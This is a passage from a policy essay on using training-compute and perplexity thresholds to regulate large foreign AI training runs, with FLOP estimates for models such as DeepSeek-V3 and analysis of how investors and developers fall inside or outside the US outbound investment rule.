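Earlier models can also count toward the total. When a developer transfers knowledge from one model to another, the U.S. Department of the Treasury adds together the compute used to train both. If a training rule did the same and the earlier model took 5 × 10^25 operations, the 90-day run would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26, which a US person could not work out just by counting the chips in the data center.

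An outside estimate is therefore more useful as a reason to ask questions than as proof of a violation. A regulator could require US persons to ask for the developer's own figures whenever a reasonable estimate came within a factor of three of a threshold. In this example, that margin would allow for faster arithmetic and higher utilization, and people connected with much smaller runs would not have to ask.

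### Ignorance and honest mistakes

The inquiry test removes much of the advantage that a knowledge standard might otherwise give people who ask no questions, but the government still has to show what a reasonable inquiry would have found. A person who never asked can reply that a secretive foreign developer would have refused to answer or lied. A training rule could deal with this by making the failure to ask a violation, whatever the answer would have been.

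An investor whom a company deceives despite a reasonable inquiry lacks the required knowledge, so the standard does not in principle punish honest error. But the investor cannot be sure that the Treasury will agree, and may abandon a harmless deal to be safe. Latham & Watkins' *Congress Enacts Changes to Outbound Investment Security Program* (2025) describes the COINS Act's process for confidential feedback on proposed investments. That process may help little when the investor lacks the facts, because the Treasury's answer may depend on what the investor can tell it.

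A safe harbor would offer more certainty, and the outbound rule already has narrow ones. The Treasury Department (2024) protects American executives who recuse themselves from a foreign company's deal, and the rule exempts limited partners who obtain a binding assurance about how their money will be used. Both steps are meant to keep the American's influence or money out of the deal. Even with a developer's warranty about compute, however, the American's money or chips still support the training run.

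That difference is a reason to demand more than a warranty. But the Treasury's objection that transactions vary too much for fixed steps is weaker for training. The important facts about large runs are much the same each time: the chips, the dates, the compute total and who is in charge. A safe harbor could therefore require a contract in which the developer:

- states the planned compute and how it calculated the figure;
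- promises to give notice before any change that would take the run over a threshold;
- lets the US person obtain records of chip use from the data center operator;
- allows the US person to stop payments or withdraw the chips if the developer breaks these terms.

A US person who obtained these terms, checked them against public information and followed up on warning signs would not face penalties if the developer lied. A dishonest developer might still sign, and the run would go ahead without a review. The operator's records make such deception harder, because the developer would also have to falsify them or hide some of its chips. The safe harbor should cover only penalties for what the person did not know. Anyone who learns the truth should still have to report it and withdraw support.

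Lenders have begun to standardize contract terms for the outbound rule. *Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026), an advisory from the loan market trade association LSTA, offers members sample provisions for credit agreements. An industry can evidently draft such terms without a statute requiring them, but a minority investor competing for a place in a popular lab has little power to make a foreign developer accept them. If the law required the terms, the developer could not avoid them by choosing a different American investor, though it could still turn to non-American investors.

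## Whether compute thresholds pick out the right training runs

An investor or data center operator who learns a foreign run's training compute still needs a threshold to compare it with. The outbound rule requires notice at 10^23 operations, and its prohibition applies at 10^25, or at 10^24 when a model learns mainly from biological sequences. A threshold works well if most runs above it deserve a regulator's attention and most runs below it do not. The highest threshold in US state law, 10^26, no longer clearly meets that standard. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less training compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

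### The Treasury's choice in 2024

The Treasury's 2024 draft left the thresholds open. The National Law Review reported at the time that the Treasury was considering 10^24, 10^25 or 10^26 for the general prohibition, and 10^23, 10^24 or 10^25 for biological models. The final rule set both thresholds at the middle option. For notice, the Treasury chose the lowest threshold it had proposed, according to a later National Law Review article.

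Two of the options, 10^26 for general models and 10^23 for biological ones, had already appeared in President Biden's October 2023 order on AI as thresholds for reporting large training runs. That order sought information mainly from American companies, which had the largest runs. A ban on investing in Chinese developers with a threshold of 10^26 would probably have covered no Chinese model that existed in 2024. A threshold of 10^24 would have covered ordinary commercial chatbots, although the Treasury wanted to leave civilian systems alone where it could.

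In its final rule in the Federal Register, the Treasury says that dividing the program into notices and prohibitions helps limit the effect on investors. Setting the reporting threshold at a hundredth of the compute that triggers the ban also lets officials watch a developer for several generations of models before they have to block investment in it.

Biological models have a lower threshold because they can be dangerous at a smaller size. ESM3, a protein model that the American company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 1.07 × 10^24 operations to train, which is just above the biological threshold and about a tenth of the general one.

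The Treasury can change the thresholds by issuing another regulation, without Congress. Its October 2026 proposal would remove them for AI.

### The same number in other laws

The European Union, California and New York also use training compute, but they attach different consequences to it.

| Training compute above | Outbound rule (2024) | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
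| 10^23 | Notice | Rough guide to which models count as general-purpose | No effect |
| 10^24 | Prohibition, for biological models | No further effect | No effect |
| 10^25 | Prohibition | Presumption that the model poses systemic risk | No effect |
| 10^26 | No further effect | No further effect | The model counts as a frontier model |

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses a systemic risk, but a provider can argue that its model does not, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model that does. The outbound rule is less flexible, because an investor who shows that a large Chinese model is harmless still needs a national interest exemption to invest. California's SB 53 also uses a fixed figure, although the state's Department of Technology is to recommend updates every year.

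An American developer could train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations in Abu Dhabi and sell it in Paris and Los Angeles. The EU would require a risk assessment, but California would not count the model as a frontier model. California's threshold made more sense when people assumed that the most capable models would be well above it.

### DeepSeek-V3 and other models

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese lab DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows how much depended on the Treasury's choice. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, a design known as a mixture of experts. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

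6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek's training run used 33 times the compute that triggers notice and a third of the compute that triggers prohibition. An American fund could therefore have bought shares in DeepSeek and reported the purchase, as long as no other part of the prohibition applied. If the Treasury had set the prohibition threshold at 10^24 operations, the purchase would have been unlawful.

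The result depends on counting only the active parameters. Using all 671 billion, the formula gives 6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the prohibition threshold, but the chips never performed most of those operations. The hardware figures support the lower number. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for the main stage of training, on chips with a peak speed of roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At about 35% of that peak, which is normal for a large run, the chips would have performed 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

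The same formula places other models whose developers have published the necessary figures:

| Model | Developer's country | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | United States | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | China | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | China | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
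| Qwen3-235B (2025) | China | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | United States | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |

The three Chinese models, each from a different company, all fall between the notice and prohibition thresholds. They were among the best open models of their time, so if these were their developers' largest training runs, the prohibition missed strong Chinese developers. A successor would need two to four times as much compute to cross the prohibition threshold of 10^25 operations, and some Chinese models of 2026 may well have done so.

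Placing the leading American models of 2026 is harder because the large labs usually keep their compute secret for competitive reasons. One exception came on December 4, 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of the company's models used considerably less than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification from McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning. In reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the claim covers "most" models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more. McCandlish also expects a threshold of 10^25 to cover more Claude models, which implies that some used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

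By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, mostly from rough estimates. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. A regulator with the capacity to read 15 safety cases a year could not keep up if that number rose to 100. Kumar and Manning found that a relative threshold, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, would cover 14 to 16 models a year, a much steadier number. But developers could not easily plan around such a threshold, because a competitor's secret run might raise it.

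### How a capable model stays below a threshold

Better algorithms are the most important way for capable models to fall below a compute threshold, even when developers aren't trying to evade it. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance was halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At eight months, a model that once took 10^26 operations to train would take 10^25 after about 27 months, or 17 to 47 months across the full range. A fixed threshold therefore lets through increasingly capable models. McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to algorithms and expects the pace to increase as AI does more of the research.

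Reinforcement learning can also improve a model greatly without adding much compute. Suppose DeepSeek-V3's developers had trained it further on one trillion tokens that it generated itself. At 10 operations per parameter per token, this would take 3.7 × 10^23 operations and raise the total by only 11%. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same score on the first stage of training, but o3 scored 149 on a composite capability scale and GPT-4o scored 127, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A rule that didn't count the compute used for reinforcement learning would make the problem worse. California's law and the EU AI Act both count it.

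Distillation trains a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher" model. Suppose the teacher took 10^26 operations and the student took 3 × 10^24. The student alone is below the prohibition threshold, but the Treasury adds the teacher's compute, which makes the total 1.03 × 10^26. This keeps distilled models from escaping the threshold, but it covers too many of them, because even a tiny student of a very large teacher would exceed every threshold. The method is also hard to apply when one company distills another's model, since the student's developer may not know the teacher's compute.

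A similar question, on a smaller scale, is whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. A model with 500 billion active parameters performs about 10^24 operations to write one trillion tokens of training text, nearly a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took to train. The EU AI Act counts this compute toward the total. A training rule should do the same, at least for data that the developer generates for the run, because the developer could otherwise shift work from training to data generation.

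Some capabilities appear only when the model is used in certain ways, such as when a user lets it reason at length or has it try a problem a thousand times and keeps the best answer. For a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, a thousand attempts of 100,000 tokens each take about 7.4 × 10^18 operations, less than 1/400,000 of its training compute. Training thresholds don't count these operations, and including them would barely change the total. A safety case therefore has to include tests of the model under the most favorable conditions a user could pay for.

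### Runs split between companies or countries

A duty on the developer still applies when one company divides a run among several countries, but it is easier to avoid when different companies handle different stages. Suppose an American company trains a model in the Emirates with 6 × 10^25 operations and then transfers it to a partner in Malaysia, which adds 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. Neither company reaches a 10^26 threshold, but the model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total. A training rule would have to count all the operations used to train the model, whichever company performed them, and place the duty on the company that takes the total over the threshold. If that company is a Malaysian partner outside US jurisdiction, the American company should have to include the partner's planned work in its notice.

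A company could also train four specialist models with 3 × 10^25 operations each and use software to send every question to the right one. The four would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total, but no single model would exceed 10^26. A ban on evasion would catch this only if the regulator could show that the company split the training to avoid the threshold, and companies have ordinary reasons to build specialist models. The regulator could instead add up the compute used to train all the models that a developer plans to offer as one system. This would fit the outbound rule, which covers an AI "system", better than it would fit laws that cover a "model".

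### Counting a modified model

The outbound rule's prohibition covers a company that "develops any AI system that is trained using" more than 10^25 operations, in the wording of JD Supra's *Legal Update*. The threshold applies to the system, and developing a system includes substantively modifying it. On that wording, a Chinese startup could reach the prohibited tier with little training of its own. If it substantively modified Llama 3.1 405B using 10^22 operations and sold the result, it would be developing a system trained using 3.8 × 10^25 operations in total.

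Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, by contrast, a company that modifies another's general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^25 floating-point operations, more than a thousand times what the startup used.

Neither method transfers well to training runs. The outbound rule's method is reasonable for deciding whether an American should fund the startup, but for training it would require a safety case from thousands of people who modify a large open model. The European method would miss reinforcement learning that makes a model much more capable with a tenth of the original compute. A training rule could count the inherited compute only when the new work is substantial, say above 10^24 operations. The startup would then not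 have to file, but a developer that added 5 × 10^24 operations to a very large model would.

### A cheap first filter

Most of the arguments for and against compute thresholds had been made by 2024. Heim and Koessler argued that training compute correlates with capability and risk, and recommended it as a first filter for deciding which models deserve scrutiny. They warned against using it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argued that existing thresholds were shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

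Events since then support Hooker on the numbers. McCandlish said relying on 10^26 alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53 and has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. This recommendation carries some weight because it goes against Anthropic's interest. The company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so it expects the lower threshold to bring more of its own models under regulation than of theirs.

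A lower threshold does not solve the underlying problem if efficiency keeps improving. backslashN sees the disclosure as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. Such plans assume that small, unmonitored clusters will not be able to produce a dangerous model for some time. If 10^25 operations are enough to produce one, many more clusters would need monitoring. A cluster of 2,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, could complete such a run in about five months at 40% utilization.

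However, a compute threshold can still be a useful filter. It can let a regulator ignore small runs with little effort, even if it is a poor guide to which large runs are risky. McCandlish still regards compute as an important foundation of AI development, but wants regulation to also consider capabilities and how fast AI is accelerating research. Compute is also the only one of these measures that an outside investor or chip supplier has much chance of estimating before a run begins.

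### Perplexity and other measures of capability

If efficient algorithms can defeat a compute threshold, a law could measure what the training produces. OpenAI's chief scientist made the most specific recent proposal. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for comparing developers by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens:

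log-perplexity = −(1/N) × sum of log(probability the model gave each correct token)

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Developers usually call the logarithm of perplexity the pretraining loss, because they measure it after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text.

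*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published figures fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. He proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. His proposal, which *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes at length, is for an industry standard, not a law.

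Perplexity reflects improvements in algorithms, because a more efficient training run reaches a lower loss with the same compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who for this reason considers perplexity "directionally much better than just compute."

A limit on loss misses what happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's graph, so nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same objection on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomes OpenAI's proposal and publishes Anthropic's own loss figures, but notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored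 137 on the capability scale against o3's 149, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and allowed the more capable o3.

Kaplan makes two further objections. A developer could change its training method so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable, and would lose almost nothing by doing so. A limit on pretraining would also push companies toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan believes carries a greater risk of teaching models to act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practice, contributed to some recent incidents.

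Comparing models from different companies is difficult too. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 70. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56. A regulator could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead.

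Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set. They worry more that developers would game the measure. A model that could never produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text and still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to reveal abilities the developer had hidden. Larsen and colleagues still favor a perplexity limit because a concrete measure is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, and because regulators could improve the standard over time.

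A perplexity threshold would also become outdated, though perhaps more slowly than AI advances overall. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open reasoning models with the same perplexity have improved 52% as fast as the open frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this also holds for the leading labs' closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

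Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the dangers a safety case has to address. But a duty that applies before training needs a trigger that is already available by then, and the measures differ greatly in how well they meet that requirement.

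| Measure | Available before the run | Registers better algorithms | Registers reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, as a plan | No | Yes, if the rule counts it |
| Perplexity | Only as a forecast | Yes | No |
| Capability tests | Only for earlier models | Yes | Yes |

### A threshold for notice and a threshold for safety cases

Developers should have to give notice of training runs above about 10^24 operations. At the chip rent assumed for the Abu Dhabi run, that much compute costs about $1.4 million, so a short filing would add little to the budget. Starting at 10^23, as the outbound rule does for investments, would cover runs that cost around $140,000 and models smaller than GPT-3. Starting at 10^25 would give the regulator little warning if developers learned to do with 5 × 10^24 operations what now takes several times as much. The notice should state the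 planned compute for each stage, including reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and the developer's forecast of the final loss. Over a few years, these notices would let the regulator see how quickly the thresholds become outdated.

A safety case takes far more work to write and review. Requiring one for every run above 10^25 would cover many models no more capable than those already in public use, while a threshold of 10^26 would miss some of the most capable models. The developer's record can help tell these runs apart. A rule could require a safety case for every run above 10^26, and for runs above 10^25 by any developer whose existing models have scored above a set level on tests for dangerous capabilities, evasion of monitoring or acceleration of AI research. The developer knows those results before the run starts, and it cannot avoid the lower threshold simply by training more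 efficiently.

Outsiders' duties should not depend on test results they cannot see. A minority investor usually cannot find out how a developer's unreleased models performed, so a foreign developer's results should lower the threshold for an American investor only after the regulator has published the developer's name.

The hypothetical company that planned a run of 3 × 10^25 operations in Abu Dhabi would still only have to file a notice if its earlier models had exceeded none of the danger levels. If its latest model had given meaningful help with biological weapons, the same run would need a safety case. A new company with no earlier model could train a model with up to 10^26 operations without a safety case. The regulator should therefore also be able to require one when a notice describes an unusually efficient method or a forecast loss close to that of the leading models.

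## Foreign projects the rule does not reach

A compute threshold matters only if someone connected with the training run must comply with it. Many Americans involved in AI training abroad have no duty under the 2024 outbound rule, because it covers only investments with some connection to China. Congress or a regulator could extend the duty to them by redrafting the definitions. But no definition of a US person would cover a project that foreigners own, pay for and run with no Americans involved.

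### Four cases that involve an American

In each case below, the model takes more than 10^23 operations to train, the rule's threshold for notice.

| What the American does | Duty under the 2024 rule | Change that would create a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Rents a cluster in Malaysia and trains its own model there | None | Training the model in a joint venture with a Chinese company |
| Buys 20% of a private Paris lab with no Chinese ties | None | Chinese investors already holding 50% of the lab |
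| Licenses software to a private Shanghai lab for cash | None | Taking payment in shares or warrants |
| Buys shares in a listed Shanghai lab on an exchange | None | Gaining a board seat with the shares |

The Malaysian cluster is outside the rule because of its location. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024) covers leased property only in a country of concern. The cluster would be outside the rule even if the landlord were a Chinese company, since a tenant gets no stake in its landlord. A training rule could easily close this gap by applying to the start of a training run, which would cover the developer wherever it rented chips.

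The Paris lab is harder to cover. The October 2026 proposal would extend the rule to companies that a Chinese person can direct by contract, but neither version would cover a lab with no Chinese links. A training rule could drop the requirement of a Chinese connection and cover any American who funds a large run. It would then need a test for whose money paid for the run. If the rule covered only money committed to a particular run, a lab that raised $500 million from an American fund and $500 million from an Emirati one could free the American fund from its duty by attributing the whole cost of the run to the Emirati money. A better test would presume that an investor funds a run if it bought newly issued shares in the previous year and holds a board seat or at least 10% of the lab.

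The rule's six kinds of transaction do not include supply and license contracts, although export controls may apply to those contracts. Whether the rule applies can depend more on how the American is paid than on what the American supplies. If the Shanghai lab paid for a $50 million software license with $25 million in cash and $25 million in warrants (rights to buy shares later), the rule would cover the warrants as a contingent equity interest, even though the lab would get the same software by paying entirely in cash.

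That distinction makes little sense for training. A license to modify an American model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would save the foreign lab about $42 million in chip rent, at the prices assumed earlier, and would probably help it more than the same amount in cash. A training rule could cover contracts to supply models or computing power when the supplier knows the customer will use them in a run large enough to need a safety case. Extending it to every supplier of ordinary software would burden many companies with little influence over the run.

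The listed Shanghai lab falls under the exception for publicly traded securities. Most purchases on an exchange send the buyer's money to another shareholder, so the company gets nothing to spend on chips. But if a listed lab sells $1 billion of new shares to build a data center, the buyers are paying for the data center. The underwriting guidance that McDermott describes shows that the exception can cover new money too. A training rule could keep the exception for existing shares and remove it for large purchases of new ones.

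### Projects without American investors

DeepSeek shows how far a lab can get without American investors. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that High-Flyer, a hedge fund also started by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for all of the lab's work until 2026. At $2 per chip per hour, the main stage of DeepSeek-V3's training would have cost about $5.3 million. The company's full spending on chips, staff and experiments was much higher, but a successful hedge fund could afford it. The run used more than three times the 10^24 operations suggested earlier as a threshold for notice, but an adapted rule would not have required notice because no American started, funded or controlled the run.

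DeepSeek then raised money from other Chinese investors. Its first outside round, in June 2026, raised roughly 50 billion yuan, or about $7 billion. Dina reports that Liang committed 20 billion yuan of his own money, while the technology company Tencent was considering about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. Together, these would make up 70% of the round. Liang's share kept him in control.

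A second round followed in November. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports from company registration records that the new investors hold 17.3% of DeepSeek through a joint vehicle, at a valuation of about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion). That makes their stake worth about 106 billion yuan, close to the final fundraising target of 105.5 billion yuan in earlier reports. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* also puts the round at nearly $16 billion and says some of the investors are among China's most powerful state-backed institutions.

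Two state-controlled investors, China Mobile and an entity under Citic Securities, each contributed about 7.7%, or roughly 16 billion yuan ($2.4 billion) combined. China Telecom, another state company, also took part, so the state's total was larger.

Some American money may still be in the round. Investment firms such as IDG Capital and Gaorong Capital took part, and an American could be a limited partner in one of their funds. Under the outbound rule, that American might have to report the investment or avoid it, depending on when they made the commitment and what the fund promised. But a limited partner has no say in how DeepSeek trains its models, and DeepSeek could easily do without the money. Yicai Global cites earlier reports that the company doubled its target from 50 billion yuan because of overwhelming demand.

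Gulf governments also pay for AI projects, but those projects have more American links. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government research center, released Falcon 180B, a 180-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 used. The money was Emirati, but the institute rented up to 4,096 Nvidia chips from Amazon's cloud service to train the model. If an adapted rule covered suppliers of computing power, Amazon would have had a safety duty.

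Newer Gulf projects are much larger. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips or the equivalent. Even if each chip performed only 10^15 operations per second, which understates its speed, 35,000 of them at 40% utilization would perform about 1.1 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. Either company could therefore do a training run above the assumed threshold for a safety case.

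Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. G42 is closely tied to the Emirati state, but Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024 and received a board seat. Under the adapted rule, Microsoft's director could not approve a large G42 run that lacked a safety case. But the director could comply by staying out of the decision, and G42 could then start the run. Microsoft would have a duty of its own only if its investment counted as funding the run.

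### What the projects still need from Americans

Every project described here has used American-designed chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia H800s, a version that Nvidia made for the Chinese market under earlier export rules. Money cannot easily remove this dependence. DeepSeek's November funding round would pay for more than 100 training runs of 10^26 operations at the chip rent assumed earlier, but only if the company could get enough chips. Chip controls can therefore affect a project that has no American investor.

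Cloud services and customers matter more in the Gulf than in China. Plans for Gulf data centers rely on having American companies as tenants, and those companies could refuse to share a site with an operator that ignored safety conditions. China's DeepSeek publishes its model parameters for anyone to download and has a large market at home. Losing American customers would cost it some revenue but would be unlikely to stop it from training.

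The projects also differ in how much they depend on American staff. DeepSeek has hired mainly from Chinese universities, while Gulf labs recruit internationally. The outbound rule applies to Americans in senior positions at foreign companies, but writing training code for a foreign lab is not a covered transaction. Extending a training duty to American engineers would let the United States influence more foreign projects, but the duty would fall on people who often cannot see the whole training plan and could lose their jobs for asking about it.

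A duty on US persons could affect some Gulf projects through their American suppliers, directors and staff. It would have almost no effect on a lab like DeepSeek, and redrafting the definition of funding would not help when the funders are Chinese.

### How much American investment mattered

Before the rule, American investors supplied at most 37% of the money that Chinese AI companies raised between 2015 and 2021, according to CSET's 2023 brief. The 37% is an upper limit because it includes what co-investors paid.

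The brief's figures imply that Chinese AI companies made about 2,360 deals in those years and raised about $109 billion. Deals with an American investor averaged about $100 million and the others about $35 million. American participation may have attracted other investors. The U.S. Department of the Treasury lists better access to additional financing among the benefits that often come with American investment. Americans may also have chosen companies that could already raise large sums. CSET's totals cannot separate the two explanations, and the data end before the boom in large language models.

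The November DeepSeek round alone raised about 39% as much as CSET's 401 deals combined. American money matters much less to a leading Chinese lab now than it seems to have in 2015–2021, at least as a source of cash. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, argues in Wiseman and Tang's report that capital can speed up military-relevant capabilities as surely as technology transfer can. That may be true of a young company with few other backers. DeepSeek built V3 without any venture investors, American or Chinese, so it also lacked the coaching and contacts that the Treasury worries about.

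There is little data from after the rule took effect. The U.S. Department of the Treasury received roughly 100 notices in 21 months, which show that some Americans are still investing in Chinese technology companies. The number of notices is not evidence that investment continued at its old rate. It averages about 57 a year, the same as CSET's deals, but the notices include investments in chip companies and leave out prohibited deals, and several American investors in one deal may each have to file. If the Treasury adopts its proposed ban on AI investments, it will lose most of the information about AI that it gets from the notices.

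US restrictions may also have encouraged Chinese investors. Dina (2026), in *China’s AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days*, credits US pressure with fueling a boom that includes DeepSeek's June round and 381 unicorns, private companies worth at least $1 billion. DeepSeek is weak evidence for this because it took no outside money even before 2025, when the outbound rule had not taken effect and Americans were free to invest. Investors could also have been so eager in 2026 because DeepSeek had a strong model and the government wanted a domestic champion.

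### Ceasing to be a US person

A developer that already has American owners and staff would have to restructure to avoid the duty. The outbound rule would make this too easy, because it defines American companies more narrowly than Chinese ones.

| Test | Chinese company | American company |
|---|---|---|
| Place of legal organization | Counts | Counts |
| Headquarters or principal place of business | Counts | No separate test |
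| Ownership | 50% or more of shares, votes or board power makes a foreign company Chinese | More than 50% of votes or board power makes the American owner responsible for a foreign company |
| Control by contract | Counts if the Chinese government has it | Counts only for certain roles, such as managing member |

Suppose an American developer incorporated in Delaware creates a holding company in Singapore, and the developer's shareholders exchange their shares for shares in the holding company. The Delaware company becomes a subsidiary of the Singapore company, which then sets up another subsidiary in Malaysia to train the models. The Delaware company is not the Malaysian company's parent, so it has no duty to supervise the training, even if the same engineers in San Francisco do the work.

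The Treasury could argue that the Singapore company is still a US person if its managers run it from San Francisco, because the definition includes "any person in the United States". The rule does not define when a company organized abroad is "in" the country. A training rule could remove the doubt by copying the outbound rule's test for Chinese companies and covering any developer with its headquarters or principal place of business in the United States. The Treasury has proposed tightening that test, and Rhodium Group expects the change to bring in many Chinese biotech companies that are registered in the Cayman Islands but do their work in China.

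US tax law offers a second safeguard. If the shareholders of an American company end up owning at least 80% of its new foreign parent, the tax code generally treats the parent as American, unless the group has substantial business in the new country. A similar clause would cover the Singapore company, since its owners have not changed. The developer could avoid this by merging with a large foreign company, but its shareholders would then have to give up part of the business.

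The duty can also continue after a company moves abroad if Americans control it or help run it. A parent under the outbound rule can be an individual. If an American founder holds 55% of the Singapore company's votes, that company and the Malaysian subsidiary are both the founder's controlled foreign entities. An American chief executive with too few votes for control would still need to stay out of any decision to do something the rule prohibits Americans from doing. For an investment, that means leaving one negotiation to colleagues, but a chief executive or head of research could hardly stay out of the company's most important training run for months.

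Spinning off a foreign lab is a subtler way to avoid the duty. A developer could keep 50% of the votes, take 90% of the profits and retain an exclusive license to the finished models. The developer would not be the lab's parent, because a parent must hold more than half the votes, regardless of its share of the profits. The lab could train whatever the developer asked for, with money from foreign investors.

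Under the outbound rule, an American who makes a covered transaction through an intermediary is treated as making it indirectly. A training rule with the same provision could treat the spun-off lab's run as the developer's own if the developer ordered it. A test based on control by contract would be clearer. The Treasury has proposed to apply that test to all Chinese persons, and a training rule could use the same wording for American developers. An exclusive license, a service agreement and a promise to supply the engineers would together be good evidence of control.

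A foreign lab with a few American shareholders can more simply buy them out. This could be cheap. If Americans own 8% of a lab worth $2 billion, another investor needs only $160 million to replace them. Redrafting the rule cannot prevent this, because afterward the lab has no American shareholders.

### Whether a duty would drive projects away

Opponents of a duty can point to that buyout. The training would continue, but the United States would lose an American shareholder who could ask questions and report the answers. Rhodium Group describes a similar fear at the Treasury that American drug companies will lose access to Chinese biotechnology research while European competitors keep it. In both cases the restriction applies to the Americans, and the foreign company can find other partners.

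The argument is much weaker for a leading American developer. It could raise some of its money elsewhere, as DeepSeek's funding rounds and the Gulf funds suggest, but it would also have to move researchers who live in the United States, keep its American customers and go on buying American chips. Redwood Research, whose essay on emigration is cited above, expects the government to stop a leading company from leaving. If the developer moved only its legal home, it would keep its staff and customers but remain under the duty because of the tests for headquarters and continuing ownership. To escape those tests, it would have to give up much of what makes it a leading developer, and avoiding a 30-day delay that costs $144 million in idle chips is a poor reason to do that.

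New companies have more freedom because researchers who leave an American lab can start one in Paris or Abu Dhabi, with no offices or shareholders to move. A safety case required only above 10^26 operations would be a distant concern for most of these founders, and access to investors and colleagues in San Francisco would usually matter more. The risk of them starting abroad would grow if a regulator set low thresholds or decided slowly, because they would hear about it from companies already under review.

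Other governments may also make it harder for companies to move. Rhodium Group notes that Beijing is building up its own outbound restrictions. A Chinese lab might therefore need permission at home to become a Singapore company and attract American money. If more countries restrict their AI companies from leaving, developers will have fewer places to go, though the countries' reasons may be unrelated to safety.

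These differences favor a strict duty for developers and a lighter one for minority investors. A developer that trains its own models should need an accepted safety case, because it is unlikely to leave and has the power to make its training runs safer. An American who owns 8% of a French lab usually has neither the information nor the votes to produce a safety case. Requiring that investor to report what it knows about large training runs would keep an American shareholder in the lab. Forcing it to sell would transfer its shares to someone with no duty to the United States.

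## Legal authority and enforcement

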